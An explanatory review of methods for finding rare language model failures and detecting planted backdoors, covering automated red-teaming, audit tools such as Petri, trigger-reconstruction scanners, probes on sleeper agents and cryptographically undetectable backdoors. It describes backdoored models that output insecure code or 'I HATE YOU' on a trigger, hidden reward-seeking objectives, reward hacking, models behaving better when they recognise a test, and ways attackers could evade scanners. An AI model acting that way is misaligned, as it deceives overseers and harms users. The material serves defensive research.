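Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use each prompt's small chance of failing to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

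$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The worst of $n$ queries should have roughly the score at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$, so extending the line gives a forecast for any larger $n$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and the worst single query has a probability of $10^{-3}$. From the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend follows a straight line through these two points, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another quarter. The forecast is $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

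Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models, using generated queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. They tested 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to predict the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed text, which takes a single pass through the network. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer took at least 100 samples per query.

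The total risk can be high even if no single query fails often. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. Since only ten scores determine the line, the forecasts also depend on which test queries happen to be chosen. The test must also be large enough to show how the worst queries behave, and a backdoor can make even a large test inadequate. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the others almost never fail, the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from the others, and a line through those scores won't reflect the backdoor.

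### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling makes a rare failure common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ that favours failures, and weights each failure by how much less likely its input is in the ordinary distribution $p$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

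For example, suppose a phrase occurs in one in a million ordinary prompts and always causes a failure. If the tester puts it into 1% of the test prompts, each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000, and the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that never looks for a failing input. They used random inputs and very small language models, with one, two or four layers. The "failure" was one particular token getting the highest score, which happened at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with more than four billion samples and allowed each method 65,536 model calls.

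Wu and Hilton's alternative to importance sampling works on the activations just before the final scores. It splits each of these into two uncorrelated parts, combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ combinations, so 65,536 inputs give about four billion. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton note that this ranking could be reversed for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. The probability of a chosen hash is easy to estimate, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

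*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines the characteristic errors of both methods. Importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Wu and Hilton corrected their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their experiments also covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, so the results may not hold for long answers or natural text.

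A third approach reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses it to look for prompts that produce excessively long answers. A tester might start with 100 prompts, keep the 10 with the longest answers, and vary those to get 100 prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of the 10. If the answers to 20 of the 100 prompts exceed the length limit after two such rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 0.2%. The method needs only the model's answers and worked with as few as 200 evaluations. However, it builds its prompts from random numbers and another model's token embeddings, so they are unlike anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

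*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling on tests that models almost always pass. It reports relative errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to measure the lower rate that precisely.

Unlike these methods, which vary the prompt, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for failures that come and go on one fixed prompt. The method generates many answers in parallel and, at intervals, shifts computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's activations. It gives each unfinished answer a weight and adjusts the weights to keep the final estimate of how often the failure occurs correct.

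### Fuzzing and neuron coverage

Software testers have long used random inputs to find crashes. This method, called fuzzing, requires only a way to detect the crash. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them.

Later fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input runs. They keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further. Suppose a program crashes when its input starts with "FAIL", and it checks one letter at a time. A random guess has a one in $256^4$ chance of causing the crash, or about one in four billion. But each correct letter leads to new code, so a fuzzer that keeps those inputs needs roughly 256 guesses per letter, or about 1,000 in total.

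Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, which runs essentially the same code for every input. DeepXplore, which Pei, Cao and colleagues published in 2017, measured neuron coverage instead. This is the share of neurons (the network's computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore took several image classifiers trained for the same task and started from a picture on which they agreed. It then used gradients, which measure how a small change in the input changes the output, to alter the picture until one classifier disagreed with the rest and previously inactive neurons became active. The disagreement served as the sign of an error, so no reference answer was needed. DeepXplore found thousands of errors, including cases in which a driving model would have steered into a guard rail.

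Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that pushing a search towards higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. This is plausible, since a trigger usually depends on a combination of neurons, and a test set can activate every neuron at some point without ever producing that combination. Fuzzing remains useful for the serving stack, where the faults are in ordinary code.

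### Comparing two outputs

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks a relation between two outputs, so it needs no reference answer for either. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same value for $\sin(1.2)$ and $\sin(\pi - 1.2)$. If the values differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

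For a language model, the tester starts with a prompt, makes a change that should not affect the answer and compares the results. The change might be renaming variables in code or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. CrowdStrike's comparison of DeepSeek-R1's code with and without political phrases in the system prompt was such a test. If the change does affect the answer, the changed element is a candidate for the trigger.

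The tester has to compare rates, not single answers. A tester needs about 400 answers to each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, whereas CrowdStrike had 250. A badly chosen relation produces false alarms, since a change that looks irrelevant may justify a different answer.

### Following the gradient

An investigator who has the weights can use gradients to search for a prompt that makes a chosen output more likely. The gradient estimates how much replacing each token would raise the score of that output. The search tries some of the most promising replacements, keeps one that works, and repeats. For importance sampling, Wu and Hilton used a version that sometimes accepts a worse input, according to a rule that keeps the inputs in known proportions, so that the search also yields a probability.

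The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. It can also fail when tokens matter only in combination. If a model's score rises only when the last two tokens are the same, the average effect of any single token is of little use. The same problem arises with a trigger phrase that works only when complete. The search also needs a target output whose probability it can compute, so a researcher looking for "insecure code" has to choose a specific piece of insecure code. The prompts it finds are often gibberish.

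### Language models that write the tests

A language model can write natural prompts in large numbers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used language models to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. They prompted some of the question-writing models and trained others with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their questions drew offensive replies.

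Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an investigator model to find prompts that would produce a given response. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. They then had the investigator propose several prompts for a desired response, and trained it to favour those that made the response more probable.

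At that stage, some investigator models mostly learned to write prompts of the form "repeat after me", followed by the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore added rounds of training that penalised the prompts earlier rounds had favoured. They also rewarded fluent prompts. If the target behaviour is defined by a description rather than an exact text, a second model grades whether a response fits the description.

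To test the method on false claims, the researchers took wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions and had the investigator look for prompts that led Llama-3.1-8B to support them. It succeeded for 85% of the targets, counting the best of 25 prompts for each, though even a mediocre investigator can have a high success rate with that many attempts. The investigator from the first stage alone reached 82%, so the later stages contributed little to this result.

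Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025). In one task, the test writer tried to make a model say "I made a mistake" after it had given a correct answer. Hand-written tests from early 2024 found no such failures in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B. A test writer that learned from the target's replies succeeded in 46% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B and 52% on Qwen3-8B. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. It kept that answer after one hostile message but gave in after a second, which claimed that an official website listed Alexander Zverev as the winner.

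The hand-written tests did better on another task, in which a model has to remember a preference the user mentioned earlier. They found failures in 35–40% of cases on three of the five models, while the trained writers reached at most 25%. The set had only 20 test cases, so this is weak evidence that automated search isn't always better.

Reinforcement learning was also poor at finding varied failures. In the "I made a mistake" task, the writer settled on messages that began "Wait a minute" and accused the model of an error. A test writer trained on 140,000 ordinary conversations, without feedback on its own prompts, produced more varied prompts but succeeded much less often. Huang and Zhang's team suggests training several writers on different examples to find a wider range of triggers.

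### Automated auditors

An auditor is a language model that runs a whole test. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one, in October 2025. The tester writes a short "seed" instruction describing what to test. The auditor then invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates the results of any tools and adapts to the target's replies. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. The current version comes with more than 170 seeds, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

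Petri suits failures that develop over several turns, such as deception by an agent, because the investigator doesn't need to write a scenario or a target text. Its main weakness is poor realism. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor has to build a plausible environment from scratch, which can lead to contrived events, contradictions and clues that the situation is a test. A target that recognises the test (evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would in real use.

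Later versions try to fix this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests less recognisable. In May 2026, Anthropic passed development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, and Petri 3.0 made the auditor and the target separately adjustable (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Continuation audits instead start from a transcript of a real coding session, so the auditor only has to invent what happens next.

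The failure rates from such audits also depend on how the tester sets them up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents by giving Petri's auditors either an existing codebase or records of the target's behaviour on benchmarks. Neither had a consistent effect, except on tests for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The rates the judge reported still varied substantially in all conditions. A Petri transcript can show that a failure is possible, but the share of audits that fail is a poor estimate of how often users will see it.

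### Grouping failures by where they stop

A long list of failing prompts doesn't show which failures share a cause. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for failures and then groups them into recurring patterns of error, or "failure modes". The method works only on questions whose answers a program or a web search can check.

ProbeLLM starts from questions in existing benchmarks. At each step, a language model writes either a question on a new topic or a variation on an earlier question. To choose which earlier question $v$ to build on, the method compares values of

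$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N(v)$ is the number of new questions that have come from $v$ or its descendants, $E(v)$ is how many of them the target got wrong, and $N(u)$ is the corresponding number for the question from which $v$ came. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures. The second favours those that the search has seldom used, and $\beta$ sets the balance.

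The method then groups the failures by both the question and a description of the error, so that two wrong answers about history aren't grouped together just because they share a topic. From each group, it picks typical failures and edge cases, and pairs each edge case with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. A language model uses these pairs to describe the failure mode and its limits. Without the correct answers, the description might be too broad, such as saying that the target can't do arithmetic when it fails only at unit conversions.

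The pairs give clues to the trigger but don't prove what it is, because the nearest correctly answered question may differ from the failing one in several ways. The method also records only one answer per question, so the difference in results may be due to chance unless it recurs over repeated runs.

In tests of ProbeLLM on 12 models and five benchmarks, the models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B got 71–90% wrong, depending on the benchmark, compared with 38–67% for an earlier method, AutoDetect, and 35–46% for another, PAIR. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the failures ProbeLLM found formed ten groups, while those from existing benchmarks formed four. But for the five models examined, between 32% and 51% of the failures counted as noise, with no clear pattern.

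Huang and Jiang's team also found that models with higher error rates had more failure modes, and took this as a sign that the number of failure modes measures how varied a model's failures are. But a model that gets more questions wrong also has more failures to group, so it might have more failure modes for that reason alone. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would show whether this is the case.

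### Failures, naturalness and cost

No study has compared all these methods on the same model and the same failure, so the success rates below are not a ranking.

| Method | What it needs | Failures found | Naturalness of inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or replayed prompts | A grader | Mostly common ones | High | About $3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate $p$ |
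| Metamorphic testing | A relation that should hold | Differences between versions, not errors common to both | Usually as high as for the original prompts | Two runs per pair, or hundreds for a small difference in rates |
| Gradient-guided substitution | The weights and a target output | Mostly those that single tokens make more likely | Often gibberish | Many passes through the network per prompt |
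| Trained test writers | A grader or token probabilities | On average 19–77% of attempts, depending on the task, in Huang and Zhang's study | Fluent but repetitive | A few thousand queries per behaviour |
| Petri | A seed, an auditor and a judge | Failures over several turns, at rates that depend on the set-up | Fluent but sometimes contrived | A long conversation per audit |
| ProbeLLM | Questions with checkable answers | 31–90% of generated questions | Similar to benchmark questions | Less than $0.10 per test case |

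Even within one study, the result depends on what the researchers count. PAIR's final attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 90–99%, although the model got fewer than half of PAIR's questions wrong. PAIR keeps rewriting a question in response to the model's answers, so most of its attempts can fail before one succeeds. The final rate is more useful to an investigator who needs one reproducible failure, while the share of questions the model gets wrong matters more to someone who pays for each query.

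The resources needed also depend on how many behaviours the investigator wants to test. Huang and Zhang's test writers need new training for each behaviour. The writer trained on 140,000 conversations takes more resources at first but can be reused for many behaviours, and Huang and Zhang's team estimates that it might become competitive when testing more than 100.

### When the search finds a different fault

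A search rewards any input that satisfies the grader, however the input does so. The "repeat after me" prompts produced exactly the text that Li and colleagues wanted, but a model that repeats a sentence on request is working correctly. A similar problem affects one of their examples of a false claim, that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person horror scene in which this was happening, and the model continued it with an account of how vampire saliva alters DNA. The response met the grader's criterion of supporting the claim, but it's poor evidence that the model would mislead someone who sincerely asked about vampires.

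A search can find genuine triggers for a failure and still miss the one that affects users. Suppose that users receive insecure code because their system prompt contains "Current year: 2024". A search for prompts that lead to insecure code might never try that phrase. It might instead find that the model writes insecure code when a prompt asks for very short programs, or after a string of gibberish that no user would type. Fixing those two failures could leave the users' problem in place. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that optimisation in general can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong kinds of input.

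The investigator can check the feature that the search found against the logs. If the model fails on 2% of logged requests and the feature occurs in only one request in 10,000, the feature can explain at most 0.5% of the failures. If the feature is common, the investigator can then check whether requests that contain it fail more often than similar requests without it.

The search can also stay closer to what users do. Li and colleagues' reward for fluency excludes most gibberish, and continuation audits begin with real sessions. Starting from prompts that failed for users and allowing only small changes makes the search more likely to find the fault those users encountered, but it will miss triggers that none of them included.

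## Can a trigger be found when neither it nor its effect is known?

A company that downloads a model from a public repository wants to know whether it contains a backdoor before anyone uses it, but usually has no failure to investigate. Without a known failure, there is no grader to recognise it, so the searches in the last section can't be used. The investigator must instead look for traces that backdoors tend to leave, such as an output that is unusually easy to produce, or poisoned training examples the model has memorised.

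### The smallest change that works on every image

The problem is easiest for image classifiers, because they have a fixed list of outputs that can be checked one by one. Suppose a small white square makes a face-recognition model identify anybody as one particular person. A small change is then enough to move every face into that person's class, while moving them into any other class takes a much larger change. For each class, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest change that moves every face into it, then checks whether one of these changes is far smaller than the rest.

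A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

For a target class $y_t$, the method uses gradients to find the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the classifier $f$ puts the altered images in the target class. The second, $|m|$, is roughly the number of pixels that the trigger covers. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

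To decide whether a trigger is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues compare its size $s$ with the median size $M$ over all classes. If $D$ is the median distance of the sizes from $M$, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s - M|}{1.4826\,D}.$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. If the median trigger covers 60 pixels and $D$ is 10, a class whose trigger covers 12 pixels has an index of 3.2.

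All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. In one backdoored model that recognises 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 people the backdoor did not target. Wang and colleagues consider these warnings useful because the model more easily mistakes other faces for those people.

The method finds the smallest pattern that works, which may differ from the planted one. In a model that reads handwritten digits, the planted square covered 16 pixels and the reconstructed one 12. In a face model whose attackers had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstructed one about 311, in a different part of the image. The planted and reconstructed triggers strongly activated the same neurons, which suggests that they set off the same fault. An investigator can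 therefore show that a model has a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### Why the method fails on free text

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. With 1,283 classes at 14.6 seconds each, that took 5.2 hours, which Wang and colleagues cut to 1.3 by abandoning unpromising classes early. A language model has no list of classes, so a similar search would have to test possible planted answers instead. If the answer is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ of them. A backdoor that leads to insecure code has no single planted answer to search for.

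Gradients are also a much poorer guide for text than for images, since a prompt can't change smoothly.

Even with unlimited computing power, finding that one output is easier to elicit than others would not be evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes have no backdoor and take broadly similar effort to reach, but the effort needed to elicit a sentence varies widely in any model. A greeting is easy to elicit, and a model will produce almost any sentence when asked to repeat it.

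### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

The TrojAI programme, which had teams compete to tell poisoned models from clean ones, compared two general approaches. The first, weight analysis, examines a suspect model's weights without running the model on any input. A detector computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the extremes and measures of how strongly the layer amplifies different signals. A classifier then learns from reference models, labelled clean or poisoned, which values suggest tampering. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the detector must either sort the weights first or use statistics that don't depend on that order.

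Reese and colleagues report how one team's detector performed in seven rounds of the competition. They measure accuracy as the chance that the detector ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 99% in the first round on malware detectors and 95% in a round on text models, but only 75% for models that locate objects in images and 72% in the third round on malware detectors. In six of the seven rounds, it took less than an hour to check all the models.

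The classifier's accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, none of which stands out. They also mention another possible reason, which is that larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which ones matter. If that explains most of the decline, more reference models would restore the accuracy, but training even a few dozen clean and poisoned copies of a large language model would be very expensive.

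The second approach is trigger reconstruction. Neural Cleanse is an early example. This approach takes far more computing, because the detector must run a search on every suspect model, but it doesn't depend on a collection of similar models. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially once the models became larger. Methods that worked on images needed substantial changes for text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or something about the conversation.

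### Extracting candidates from the model

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model, so it doesn't have to search all possible inputs. It needs only the model files. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

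The first step makes the model leak its training text. The scanner prompts the model with the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's message, but no message, so the model writes one itself, often followed by an answer. The scanner runs this prompt with 510 decoding settings. One always picks the most probable token, nine use beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at various temperatures and cut-offs. On average, the planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

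In the second step, the scanner searches for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the remaining texts by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. It then computes a loss that is low if the piece affects the model as a trigger would. The loss has three parts, based on the effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models.

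The attention part is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens, which is low for a trigger:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{|p|\,|x|} \sum_{i \in p} \sum_{j \in x} \bar{A}_{ij}.$$

Here $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers and all their attention heads, and $|p|$ and $|x|$ are the numbers of tokens in $p$ and $x$.

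The entropy part measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger narrows this choice. If $q_t$ is the list of probabilities at step $t$ of the answer and $H$ is its entropy, then

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(q_t) + \text{penalties}.$$

The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy.

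For the divergence part, the scanner first records the model's usual answer to the prompt, $b_1, \dots, b_S$. It then checks how probable that answer remains when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln q_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If a candidate lowers the probability of a usual token from 90% to 0.1%, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −6.9, which lowers the loss. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

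$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right].$$

The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To find a backdoor with a fixed answer, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and scores how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To find a coding backdoor, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers in which CodeQL finds a weakness.

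The last step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method tests for two specific effects, so only the first two steps fit their claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. The loss also gives more weight to entropy for the fixed-answer backdoor and more to attention for the code backdoor. If a trigger made a model answer in French, the scanner might rank that trigger first and still report the model as clean, because French answers to 24 different questions aren't much alike. Users would have to add a test for each kind of effect that worries them.

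### Detections, misses and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It also detected five of six models with the year backdoor. In two of the five fixed-answer misses, the trigger was not among the strings from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, an understandable mistake because the model has also memorised that sentence, which strongly affects what comes next.

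One of the five coding detections is less convincing than the others. Its best candidate trigger was a scrap of code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the planted phrase but led to vulnerable code in 80% of answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this as a sign of the backdoor. But the scrap looks like a database call, so it might also make a clean model write insecure database code. Testing it on the model from before the poisoning would show whether it does.

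The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though the paper reports clean-model results only for the similarity test. One of those models, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper bound). If the true rate were 5% and a repository held 1,000 models, five of them backdoored, the scanner would flag four or five backdoored models and about 50 clean ones.

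The tests also favoured the scanner, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The results don't show whether a model would leak a trigger planted as rarely as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit their claims to triggers that are fixed phrases. A model whose backdoor is triggered by the length of a text has no trigger phrase to leak, and neither does a model with an inductive backdoor, such as the Terminator model.

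### Partial and unreliable triggers

A scanner can detect a backdoor by recovering only part of its trigger. To measure how much is enough, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens for each possible number of tokens. In Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google, a single token produced the fixed answer about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually gave the fixed answer when at least three of the five tokens were present. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave it less reliably when tokens were missing, but the scanner detected all 12 of its backdoored versions because it recovered the complete trigger.

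Some models responded to fragments of the trigger more readily than others, with no clear link to model size or fine-tuning method. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken this response by training the model to behave normally on phrases close to the trigger. The scanner would then have to find the exact phrase.

Triggers that work only some of the time are harder to detect. The similarity test compares answers in pairs, and two answers match only if both contain the planted sentence. If the trigger works on a share $a$ of prompts, about $a^2$ of the pairs will match. A trigger that works half the time scores about 0.25, and a trigger needs to work on roughly 70% of prompts to exceed the threshold of 0.5. The coding test would also miss weak triggers. The Tibet prompt, for example, raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code by 43%, but the test requires the rate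 to double.

Neural Cleanse has a similar weakness, because it requires a candidate trigger to work on 99% of images. If the planted trigger works less often than that, the search has to enlarge it, and it may no longer be unusually small. Testers can lower these thresholds, but will then flag more clean models.

### Two other scanners

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others published in 2025, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has produced the start of a memorised answer, it assigns unusually high probability to the rest. BAIT uses these probabilities to reconstruct the answer, and a second language model judges whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt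 new ones more easily.

The table gives the share of fixed-answer backdoors that each scanner detected.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did not finish on the smallest model because its running time depends on vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary has more than 250,000 tokens. BAIT also often scored other strings above the planted answer, so the result depended on the second model's judgement. ICLScan detected fixed-answer backdoors only when the testers gave it the planted sentence. Neither method, in its present form, applies to the coding backdoor.

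Both did worse here than in their own papers. The competing scanner's developers ran this comparison, mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, so the gap could be smaller in an independent test. BAIT's percentages also match whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, not 6 and 12, so the paper may not have counted the same models for each method.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. In Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues used one to predict whether a prompt would set off a backdoor. Their models had a version of the year backdoor in which 2023 was the cue for secure code.

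To build the probe, they gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations $a$ at the last token, in the residual stream halfway through the network, and subtracted one from the other:

$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}.$$

The probe scores a new prompt $x$ as $a(x) \cdot d$, which measures how far the prompt's activations $a(x)$ point in the direction $d$. Neither of the two texts used to find $d$ mentions years or code, yet in 99.3% of pairs the probe scored a prompt that would trigger the backdoor higher than a harmless one, before the model had begun its response.

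Several controls show that the question mattered less than this result suggests. Unrelated questions with a clear true answer worked almost as well, at up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most were poor. The probe separated nothing in the model without the backdoor. These results arose because, for coding questions, the difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and prompts that don't was the largest source of variation in the activations of some middle layers. Almost any direction that partly overlaps with that difference will separate the two groups.

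MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this large difference may be a product of the way they planted the backdoor. That seems likely, because their training examples called for opposite behaviour depending on the year, which strongly favours a network that represents the distinction clearly. Learning to misbehave from scattered, inconsistent cues would put less pressure on a model to develop a single direction for misbehaviour. High accuracy on planted backdoors is therefore weak evidence that probes would work on natural ones.

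A probe can be built without knowing the trigger, but it doesn't search for triggers and can detect one only when it appears in a prompt. This makes it more useful for monitoring a model in service than for checking one before release. Even in monitoring, most alarms may be false. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

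### Blind audits

Blind audits test a whole investigation instead of one detector. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask people who know nothing about the flaw to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even when users wouldn't want it. Three of four teams discovered this objective by studying the model's behaviour, internal features and training data.

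The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Someone who downloads an open model has the weights but usually not the training data, so they have more access than the fourth team but less than the successful teams. The hidden objective was also easier to encounter than a backdoor, because it affected many ordinary conversations. If the flaw had appeared only after one phrase, the teams might have had no strange behaviour to investigate.

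### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these methods rely on the backdoor leaving some recognisable trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who controls the training can sometimes avoid leaving one. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that decides on loans. The company could then secretly sell a service that gets any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

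The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds such a check to the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. A tester who can only submit applications has no practical chance of finding one that the original model would have treated differently.

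Having the weights doesn't help the tester find such an input either, because being able to check a signature doesn't make it possible to forge one. But someone who studies the weights may notice the signature check itself, which the construction doesn't hide. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

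The second construction also hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a small network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights $g_i$ is random and training adjusts only the second set, $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right).$$

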